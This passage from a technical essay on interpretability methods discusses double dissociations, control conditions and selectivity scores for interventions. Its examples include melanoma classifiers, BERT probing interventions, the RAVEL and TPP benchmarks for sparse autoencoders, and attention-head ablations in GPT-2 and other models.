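Malharin, Mancini and Magnuson (2024), in *Double Dissociations Emerge in a Flat Attractor Network*, explain the logic with a damaged knee. A person with a bad knee may walk normally but be unable to run. Walking and running may still use the same system, because running may require more of the knee. A second patient who could run but not walk would be much harder to explain in this way. Likewise, a dog output that drops further than a bicycle output under one mask may just be more sensitive. If the bicycle output drops further under a second mask, that explanation becomes much less plausible.

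For masks, the strongest version of the argument compares each output's drop under the two masks. The dog logit drops more under the dog mask than under the bicycle mask (2.4 compared with 0.5), and the bicycle logit drops more under the bicycle mask than under the dog mask (2.2 compared with 0.6). If more disturbance always means a larger drop, these results can't be explained by one mask disturbing the classifier more than the other, because the stronger mask would lower both logits more, however sensitive each logit is.

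The evidence is weaker when both masks lower both outputs and differ only in which output drops further. In *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, Bullinaria describes this as a resource artefact, in which two tasks depend on the same resource in different ways. Suppose a mild mask lowers the dog logit by 1.0 and the bicycle logit by 0.5, and a harsher one lowers them by 1.2 and 2.0. The larger drop switches from dog to bicycle, but the harsher mask lowers both logits more. A single disturbance that grows stronger could produce this pattern if the dog logit falls early and then levels off.

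A crossed pattern, in which each output drops more under its own mask, could come from the masks themselves. One mask might add edges and the other change the colours, with each output sensitive to a different disturbance. The pattern doesn't rule out shared evidence either. For example, the dog logit drops by 2.4 under the dog mask and 1.1 under the leash mask, while the leash logit drops by 1.7 and 2.0. When the dog is hidden, the leash logit still falls about 70% as much as the dog logit. If disturbance doesn't explain the difference, the pattern shows that the two outputs don't depend on the same evidence in the same proportions, but they can still share much of it.

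Psychologists have often gone further and treated double dissociations as evidence that the mind has separate modules for two tasks. Bullinaria describes one patient who could read 55% of abstract words but only 36% of concrete ones, and another who could read 67% of concrete words but only 13% of abstract ones. In 1995, David Plaut showed with an artificial network that such a pattern doesn't prove there is a separate module for each kind of word.

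The network learned to get from a word's spelling to its meaning through a layer of hidden units, and a further set of "clean-up" units corrected the meaning. Plaut then removed connections at random. Damage between the spelling and hidden units mostly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections with the clean-up units mostly impaired concrete words. Both kinds of word used both sets of connections. As *Commentary on Thomas* explains, concrete words had more features of meaning, so they made better use of the clean-up connections and depended less on the direct route from spelling.

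According to Malharin and colleagues, random damage at either place could also produce either impairment, so two networks damaged in the same place could form a double dissociation. Malharin and colleagues repeated the experiment with a simpler network that had no hidden layer, testing 100 damaged copies at each of eight levels of damage. Damage between spelling and meaning again produced both impairments at every level. Damage among the units for meaning almost always impaired concrete words more, so the experiment only partly replicated Plaut's result.

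Bullinaria objects that the disagreement is largely about the word "module", since the two places Plaut damaged did contribute differently to the two kinds of word. Bullinaria also warns that small networks can produce dissociations in any direction because a single unit may have too large an effect on the output. Avoiding this can take tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task requires. Plaut's hidden and clean-up layers had ten units each, so some of the reversed cases may have occurred only because the network was small.

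*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* gives a statistical version of the warning. In its single-route network, apparent double dissociations were the two tails of a bell curve. An experimenter who tries hundreds of pairs of masks and outputs will likewise find some crossed patterns by chance, so it is better to choose the pairs in advance and check that the pattern repeats across photographs. Chater concludes that double dissociation can't, as a general principle, reliably reveal the structure of the mind, and that each case needs to be judged on its merits.

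This matters less for an output contrast than in psychology, because the contrast concerns which parts of the photograph affect which scores, and a crossed pattern is good evidence about that. The pattern does not show that the classifier contains separate dog and bicycle detectors.

### Classifiers trained to use known evidence

These diagnostics all leave some doubt, because nobody knows what evidence the classifier really uses. One solution is to train classifiers while trying to control what evidence they use, then test the method on them. Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) did this for classifiers that detect melanoma, a skin cancer, in *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*.

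The researchers' method changes an image instead of masking it. A generative model generates images of skin lesions from seven settings, one for each feature on a checklist that dermatologists use. The researchers raised one setting from 0 to 1, kept the other six fixed, and measured the change in a classifier's logit.

Like a mask that covers two objects, a single setting could affect more than one feature. Turning up "pigmentation" raised its own feature by 3.2 standard deviations and the blue-whitish veil by 7.2, as measured by a separate model that scored all seven features. Rahman and colleagues called a setting target-dominant if it raised its own feature more than any other setting did. Pigmentation met this condition despite its larger effect on the veil. Pigment network, vascular structures (visible blood vessels) and regression structures (areas where the lesion has faded) also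 met it, but the other three settings did not.

They then trained positive controls, which are classifiers that should respond most to a known feature. The first two learned to separate the top and bottom quarters of the images, one ranked by pigmentation and the other by the veil. The pigmentation control passed, but the veil control failed from all four starting points, so the method did not meet the rule the researchers had set beforehand.

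The control turned out to be at fault. Clear veils were rare, with only 41 of 33,126 images having a veil score of 0.5 or more. The two groups differed by just 0.33 standard deviations in the veil, but by 1.22 in vascular structures. The "veil" classifier had learned features that happened to accompany the veil. Turning up the vascular or pigmentation setting raised its logit by 4.9, while turning up the veil raised it by only 1.2. The method had probably described the classifier correctly, but the control's label was misleading.

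For the next controls, the researchers matched each image that scored high on a feature with one that scored low on it but was similar on the other six features. They trained four classifiers for each target-dominant setting. Because the model that supplied the generator's settings also produced the feature scores, they repeated the test with scores from a second model. A control passed if its own feature gave the largest positive and significant effect from at least three of the four starting points.

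| Feature | Passed with the first model's scores | Passed with the second model's scores |
|---|---|---|
| Pigment network | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Vascular structures | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Pigmentation | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Regression structures | 4 of 4 | Not testable: only 37 matched pairs |

The second model was trained on the same expert-labelled images as the first, so the two tests are not fully independent. The four classifiers for each feature also shared their training pairs, so their four successes are closer to one repeated result than to four independent ones.

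The negative controls were 18 classifiers trained on shuffled melanoma labels, so they had nothing real to learn about melanoma. They still responded to the settings, and the significance test flagged 13% of their results as positive effects. The rule for positive controls would have accepted four of the 18 as pigmentation detectors and one as a pigment-network detector. A classifier can therefore respond more to one change than to another without having learned the corresponding label.

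A single negative control had hidden this problem because its logits hardly varied on any image. Its largest effect was 2.3% of the typical value for the melanoma classifiers, well under the 25% limit. After the researchers divided each classifier's effects by the standard deviation of its logits on real images, this percentage rose to 47%.

They then calculated a standardized margin by subtracting the largest effect of any other setting from the effect of the target setting and dividing by that standard deviation. This is similar to subtracting the effect of the most damaging of several control masks. The margin was larger than in every shuffled-label classifier for all eight pigment-network controls, all eight vascular controls and seven of the eight pigmentation controls. For regression structures, the margins were close to zero. The researchers chose this measure after seeing the earlier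 results, so it needs a fresh test, but both it and the second model's scores make regression the least secure of the four.

Shared changes also affected the results for the real melanoma classifiers. Increasing vascular structures raised the logits of the six main classifiers by only 0.29 on average. In a regression that divided up this effect, the vascular change itself contributed 0.40 to 1.25, while decreases in other features subtracted 0.12 to 0.77. The regression explained at most 29% of the variation in the logits, so the exact amounts are uncertain, but the result suggests that a small total effect can hide a larger response to the intended feature.

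An experimenter could test output contrasts similarly, by training a "dog" output on pairs of street photographs that are matched on bicycles, benches and leashes but differ in whether they contain a dog. The contrast should then be large when a mask covers the dog and close to zero when it covers a bicycle. Outputs trained on shuffled labels would show how large a contrast can arise without real evidence.

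Matching the training photographs removes most of the co-occurrence that teaches a classifier to share evidence, so a method could pass this test and still fail on an ordinary classifier. The experimenter should also train classifiers to share evidence deliberately, for example by varying how often dogs and leashes appear together in the training photographs. The controls are behaving as the algebra predicts if the contrast between "dog" and "leash" shrinks as the two appear together more often, while the contrast between "dog" and "bicycle" stays about the same.

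## The same control for interventions inside the network

An experimenter with access to the inside of a classifier can leave the photograph intact and alter the network's activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next, to remove or change the part that represents the dog. This avoids the grey rectangle but not the general perturbation effect, because altered activations can be as unusual an input for the later layers as the rectangle is for the first. In the experiments on Gemma-2-2B described earlier, suppressing random features often removed the original answer too.

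Researchers therefore compare an intervention's effect on its target with its other effects. Several groups have turned this comparison into a score, mostly for language models. Some scores use a target and a control measured on the same input, altered once, as an output contrast does. Others use measurements from different inputs, which makes a difference between target and control harder to interpret.

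### Completeness and selectivity

*How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) uses the method most similar to the output contrast. It studies BERT, a language model that fills in missing words, on sentences such as "the boy with the keys ___ the door", where BERT should prefer "locks" to "lock". The verb should agree with the singular subject, "boy", regardless of "keys", the plural noun just before the gap. The target property is the number of the subject (singular or plural), and the control property is the number of the noun just before the gap.

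The intervention changes BERT's embedding of the gap, a vector that represents the gap in its context, to represent a plural subject or a subject with no grammatical number. Canby and colleagues then apply two validation probes, trained separately from the intervention, to the altered embedding. One predicts whether the subject is singular or plural, and the other predicts the same for the second noun. The target and control therefore come from the same instance, as the dog and bicycle logits do. Only about 17% of the sentences have a second noun of this kind and can supply a control.

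Completeness measures how close the target probe comes to the intended result. If the aim is to make the subject plural, completeness is the probability that the probe gives to "plural". If the aim is to erase the subject's number, the ideal probability is 0.5, and

completeness = 1 − 2 × |probability of "plural" − 0.5|

Selectivity measures how little the control probe moves:

selectivity = 1 − (change in the control probe's probability) / (largest change possible from its starting point)

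If the control probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9 before the intervention and 0.6 after it, selectivity is 1 − 0.3 / 0.9 = 0.67. Canby and colleagues combine the two scores into their harmonic mean, which they call reliability:

reliability = 2 × completeness × selectivity / (completeness + selectivity)

The harmonic mean is low whenever either score is low. An intervention that changed nothing would have perfect selectivity but almost no completeness, so its reliability would be close to zero.

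### Why the probes need decorrelated training data

In ordinary English, the grammatical numbers of the two nouns are correlated. Among the test sentences with a second noun, that noun is plural about 14% of the time when the subject is singular and 29% when the subject is plural. A probe trained on such sentences could learn to guess the second noun's number partly from the subject's. Changing the subject's number would then change the control probe's output even if the embedding still represented the second noun perfectly, and this flaw in the probe would make the measured selectivity too low.

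Canby and colleagues avoided this by training the validation probes on a subset of sentences in which the two numbers were independent. They left the correlation in the data for the probes that guide the interventions, because researchers often can't remove it in practice.

A probe for the second noun's number may also use the subject, even when the second noun's number is easy to read from the embedding. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) prove this in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* for a linear classifier trained to have the widest possible margin, which is the distance from its boundary to the nearest examples. They assume very favourable conditions, in which separate parts of the embedding represent the two properties and the part for the probed property is enough on its own to classify every training example. If the other property also matches the labels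 of the examples nearest the boundary, giving it some weight widens the margin.

Suppose an embedding has just two numbers, the first for the second noun and the second for the subject, with positive values meaning plural. The invented training set has four examples:

| Label of the second noun | First number | Second number |
|---|---|---|
| Plural, hard to classify | 1 | 1 |
| Plural, easy | 3 | −1 |
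| Singular, hard to classify | −1 | −1 |
| Singular, easy | −3 | 1 |

A probe that uses only the first number classifies all four correctly, with a margin of 1. A probe that adds the two numbers is no more accurate, but its margin is 2/√2, or about 1.41. Training therefore favours the second probe, even though it relies partly on the subject.

Kumar and colleagues also tested using such probes to remove a concept. The classifiers had been trained not to use the concept, so removing it should have changed nothing. One classifier judged whether a sentence contradicted another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never". The removal method, INLP, repeatedly trains a linear probe for the concept and deletes the direction that the probe uses. It eventually reduced the classifier to guessing at every level of correlation they tried except zero. A researcher who took this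 fall in accuracy as evidence that the classifier relied on negation would have been wrong.

The exception at zero correlation supports training the validation probes on independent properties. This training isn't a complete safeguard, because the proof depends only on the few examples nearest the boundary, where the two properties can match by chance even if they are independent overall. Decorrelated probes also can't separate properties that BERT itself represents together, but a low selectivity score would be correct in that case.

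### Results by method and layer

Canby and colleagues compared six methods. Three of them (FGSM, PGD and AutoAttack) use gradients to nudge the embedding until a nonlinear probe reads the opposite number. AlterRep pushes the embedding across the boundaries of a series of linear probes. INLP and RLACE try to erase the number altogether. Each method has a setting for its strength, and these final-layer results use the setting with the highest reliability:

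| Method | Aim | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Change the number | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| PGD | Change the number | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| AutoAttack | Change the number | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| AlterRep | Change the number | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| INLP | Erase the number | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Erase the number | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The ranking depends on the layer. The gradient methods were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was the most reliable in layers 10 to 12. The two erasing methods came last in nearly every layer. Canby and colleagues suggest that BERT may represent the subject's number more linearly in its later layers, so a linear method can change it there with less damage to other properties.

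AlterRep used the same linear probes as INLP, yet its completeness was three times as high. The suggested explanation is that INLP's erased embeddings, like images with grey rectangles, are unlike anything in the training data, in this case that of the validation probes. English sentences can have plural subjects, but not subjects with no number. A probe may therefore give a confident but nearly meaningless answer for an erased embedding, so INLP's low completeness could be partly a measurement error.

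AlterRep outperforms INLP only in completeness. Its selectivity is slightly lower, so these results don't resolve Kumar and colleagues' concern about collateral damage.

Crude interventions can also score too high on reliability. Suppose an intervention erases both properties, so that both probes give a probability of 0.5. Its completeness for erasure is 1. If the control probe started at 1.0, it has moved by 0.5 out of a possible 1.0, so selectivity is 0.5 and reliability is 0.67. This is well above the reliability of INLP and RLACE, although the intervention affected the target no more than the control. If the target probe had also started at 1.0, the contrast between the two probes' changes in probability would be zero. Completeness and selectivity are therefore more informative separately.

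Neither score measures how sensitive the probes are. In the final layer, the validation probe for the subject was 99.4% accurate and the one for the second noun was 88.4% accurate, so the same disturbance might change their outputs by different amounts. Random changes to the embedding, matched in size to the intervention, could show each probe's sensitivity, much as control masks do for a classifier's outputs. When Canby and colleagues used linear validation probes instead of nonlinear ones, AlterRep, INLP and RLACE all became less selective, though the order of the methods by reliability stayed the same in each layer.

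### RAVEL and facts about cities

The model's own answers can replace probes. *RAVEL* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a method can change one fact about an entity in the language model Llama-2-7B without changing others. It uses interchange interventions, a form of activation patching between two prompts.

For example, researchers run the prompt "Paris is in the continent of" and set the feature thought to represent the continent to its value from "Tokyo is a large city". If the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia", the feature influences the continent. They then make the same change in "People in Paris speak". If the answer is still "French" and not "Japanese", the change has not affected the language.

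The cause score is the share of answers about the target attribute that change to the other entity's value. The isolation score is the share of answers about the remaining attributes that stay the same, averaged over those attributes. The overall score, called disentanglement, is the average of the two.

The target and control answers come from different prompts and separate runs of the model, although the city, the source of the replacement and the altered feature stay the same. This is hard to avoid because a language model's next word gives the answer to only one question. For example, the word after "Paris is in the continent of" can't also show which language the model would name.

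Changing the prompt may make the two runs differ in more than the question. Llama-2-7B processes text from left to right, so its representation of "Paris" depends on the words before it. The first prompt starts with "Paris", while the second has "People in" before it. The same replacement may therefore disturb one run more than the other. Averaging over many prompts reduces this problem only if the differences don't all go in one direction.

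Huang and colleagues tested the methods on entities and on prompts that they had held back from training:

| Method | New entities | New prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Replace the whole representation of the entity | 40.5% | 39.5% |
| Principal component analysis | 39.5% | 39.1% |
| Sparse autoencoder | 48.6% | 46.8% |
| Distributed alignment search (DAS) | 56.5% | 57.3% |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1% | 65.6% |

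A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a model's activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. DAS learns which part of the activity to replace to change the target attribute, and the multi-task version also learns to keep the other attributes the same.

These scores are less impressive than they look, because an intervention that does nothing would score about 50%, with an isolation score near 100% and a cause score near zero. The first three methods in the table did slightly worse than this. A harmonic mean, like the one Canby and colleagues use, would give an intervention that does nothing a score near zero.

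All five supervised methods had trouble separating some pairs of attributes, including country and language, and latitude and longitude. Separating language from continent was easier. The difficulty may come from how the model stores these facts rather than from a weakness of the methods, since the same pairs were hard to separate under different training objectives.

Some attributes also depend logically on others. If an intervention makes the model place Paris in Japan, a consistent model should also place it in Asia. The isolation score counts this second change as a failure, although it follows from the first. Continent is therefore a poor control for country, for much the same reason that "animal" is a poor control for "dog".

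### Targeted probe perturbation

*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced targeted probe perturbation (TPP), a score that looks even more like an output contrast. TPP tests whether a sparse autoencoder represents similar concepts with different features. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) later included it in *SAEBench*, a widely used set of tests for sparse autoencoders.

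One version uses short biographies of people in four professions. The researchers first train a yes-or-no probe for each profession on the model's activity. To find the features most closely tied to, say, nurses, they give every feature a score:

(effect of the feature on the nurse probe) × (its average activity on nurses' biographies − its average activity on the others)

They set the N highest-scoring features to zero and measure the accuracy of all four probes again. The score for nurses is the nurse probe's loss of accuracy minus the average loss of the other three probes. If the nurse probe lost 20 percentage points and the others lost 4 on average, the score would be 0.16. The TPP score is the average of these scores over the four professions.

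The target and control probes are tested after the same ablation (the removal of features) but on different texts. Karvonen and colleagues score each probe on data for its own class, so the nurse probe has to tell nurses from other people, and the professor probe has to do the same for professors. If half of the professor probe's texts are about professors and the rest are spread evenly over the other professions, only a sixth are about nurses.

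This can make the contrast too large. A feature tied to nurses may already be zero in most biographies of professors, so setting it to zero changes nothing there. The professor probe would then keep its accuracy partly because the ablation barely altered those biographies, even if the probe relied heavily on the feature whenever it was active.

Scoring all four probes on the same biographies of nurses would keep the instance fixed, but nobody in this dataset has two of the professions. The other three labels would therefore be absent from every text, and their probes' scores would already be near the minimum. TPP uses different texts, so each control probe starts with some correct "yes" answers that the intervention could change. Instances with several labels, such as a photograph of a dog and a bicycle, would allow a control label that is present in the same instance.

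### An audit of TPP

*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines whether TPP scores are repeatable and whether they reflect the quality of the autoencoder. Chanin first ran the benchmark five times on one autoencoder for Gemma-2-2B, changing only the random seed. With 50 features removed, the standard deviation between seeds was 23% of the average score. Two single runs would have to differ by 0.083 for the difference to be reliable, which is nearly as large as the average score of 0.094.

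For the second test, Chanin trained 35 autoencoders on synthetic data made from 16,384 known features, so an autoencoder's true quality could be measured as the similarity between the features it learned and the real ones. The autoencoders had room for only 4,096 features, so the test used the rarer features, which they could not learn, as a negative control. Scores on those features should not have correlated with quality.

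| Features removed | Average score on Gemma | Variation between seeds | Correlation with quality: features within capacity | Correlation with quality: features beyond capacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.025 | 39% | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| 50 | 0.094 | 23% | – | – |
| 100 | 0.157 | 14% | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| 500 | 0.345 | 2.8% | 0.60 | 0.71 |

At the standard setting of ten removed features, TPP had essentially no correlation with quality. Removing more features improved the correlation, but the negative control did better than the real test at every size. A second measure of quality was how accurately the autoencoder's features switch on and off. For features within capacity, TPP's correlations with this measure were all negative, from −0.69 to −0.49.

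The seed noise varies between autoencoders. With 50 features removed, it was 18% for a smaller autoencoder on the same model, 7.3% for one on GPT-2 small and 5.7% for one on Llama-3.1-8B. The 23% figure is therefore towards the high end, though none of these autoencoders had low noise when only a few features were removed.

In the third test, Chanin measured scores repeatedly during training. With 50 or more features removed, TPP fell as training went on for every autoencoder tested. Karvonen and colleagues had found in 2024 that scores rose on average during training with up to 50 features removed. The two results may be compatible. The earlier training runs covered about 200 million tokens, and for two of the three types of autoencoder, most of the rise came in the first tenth of training. Chanin's longest runs covered 1.5 billion tokens, so the decline may have begun after the point where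 the earlier runs ended. A falling score is a flaw in the benchmark only if longer training gives better features, which is likely but hard to verify in a real language model.

TPP can still detect a badly broken autoencoder. When Chanin shuffled the directions of an autoencoder's features, its average TPP score fell from 0.046 to 0.004. But the score before shuffling had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs, so even this difference is less clear than it should be.

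Chanin recommends that researchers stop using TPP. The audit doesn't identify a single cause of the failures, but it notes that TPP uses only two datasets and that the score depends on how the probes are trained. Noise is also a bigger problem because the scores are low. With ten features removed, the target probe lost only 2.5 percentage points more accuracy than the others, so a small change in any probe could greatly affect the result.

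RAVEL did better on repeatability, partly because changes in its two component scores cancelled out. Over five seeds, the standard deviation was 0.019 for the cause score and 0.018 for the isolation score, but only 0.001 for their average. If the two scores varied independently, the average's standard deviation would be about 0.013. A seed that raised one score must therefore have lowered the other by almost the same amount, so the stable average is misleading because it hides this trade-off. Chanin couldn't compare RAVEL with true quality because the synthetic data contain no language.

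### Attention heads and a copying task

A third type of control uses a different task. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (Huang, 2026) applied it to GPT-2 small, which has 144 attention heads, components that move information between words. In the copying task, the prompt listed four words and then repeated the first three, so the correct next word was the fourth. The control task was simple addition.

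Huang set each head's contribution to zero in turn and measured the fall in the log-probability of the right answer, in nats (natural-log units). Huang used half of the copying examples to choose the five heads with the largest effects and the other half to test them. On the test half, removing one of these heads lowered the copying score by 0.412 nats on average, which cuts a typical probability by about a third. Removing a random head lowered it by 0.029 nats on average, and none of 1,000 random sets of five heads had as large an effect as the chosen five (p = 0.001).

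Random heads are the equivalent of control masks, and by that comparison alone the five heads look important for copying. But removing them also damaged addition. Arranged like a crossed contrast, with the addition figures calculated from the reported differences, the results are:

| | Chosen heads | Random heads | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in copying | 0.412 | 0.029 | 0.383 |
| Drop in addition | 0.273 | 0.018 | 0.255 |
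| Copying minus addition | 0.139 | 0.011 | 0.128 |

The drop on the addition task was about two-thirds as large as the drop on copying. The difference, 0.139, was larger than for most random sets, but not clearly so (p = 0.078). It shrank to 0.056 (p = 0.274) in a rerun with 500 examples of each task instead of 200. The five heads clearly matter for copying, but there is little evidence that their effect is specific to it.

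DistilGPT2, a smaller relative of GPT-2, gave a much clearer result. Intervening on its five chosen heads lowered the copying score by 0.586 nats, which was 0.492 more than it lowered the addition score. The figure for random heads was 0.023 (p = 0.001). The control task can therefore detect specific effects when they are large enough, which makes the weak result for GPT-2 more informative.

Neither model solved any of the addition problems, so accuracy could not fall. The log-probability of the correct sum could still fall, but GPT-2's average was already −7.44, compared with −0.83 for the copied word. A further fall may reflect changes in how the model predicts numbers in general, so it is weak evidence of damage to an ability to add.

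The two tasks also use different inputs, so comparing them loses much of the benefit of comparing two outputs on the same input. Setting a head to zero removes its contribution to that prompt. If a head is very active on lists of words and almost inactive on sums, zeroing it is a larger intervention in the copying task, and copying performance will fall further even if the head does nothing specific to copying. The prompts also differ in format and vocabulary, and the copying examples have no matching addition examples, so variation between prompts can't cancel as it does when two outputs share an input.

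A control from the same instance would use the logits of other words after the same copying prompt. After removing the head, the experimenter could compare the fall in the fourth word's logit with the falls for the first three words. This would show whether the head favours the correct word over the rest of the list. Testing whether the head matters more for copying than for addition would require a second task.

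Huang also found a basic error in an existing program for removing heads. The program set part of the attention layer's output to zero after the layer had already mixed the heads together. The effects it measured correlated at only 0.057 with those from the correct method, and the two methods shared none of their top five heads. No control output or control task could have corrected those results, because the program was not removing individual heads.

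*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) also compares different inputs, but uses a stricter subtraction. It defines selectivity as the damage to the target type of prompt minus the largest damage to any other type. For calculations with clock times in Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads lowered the target score by 1.875 nats and the worst-affected control's score by 0.486, giving a selectivity of 1.389 nats.

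Quirke then tested whether the most important of these heads carried the requested operation. Copying its activity from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt raised the log-probability of the addition prompt's answer by 1.209 nats. The corresponding rise was 1.338 nats in a control where both prompts asked for the same operation, so the first rise doesn't show that the head carries "add". The head seemed to carry general information about the prompt, even though removing it and the other four heads had done much more damage to the target task than to any control.
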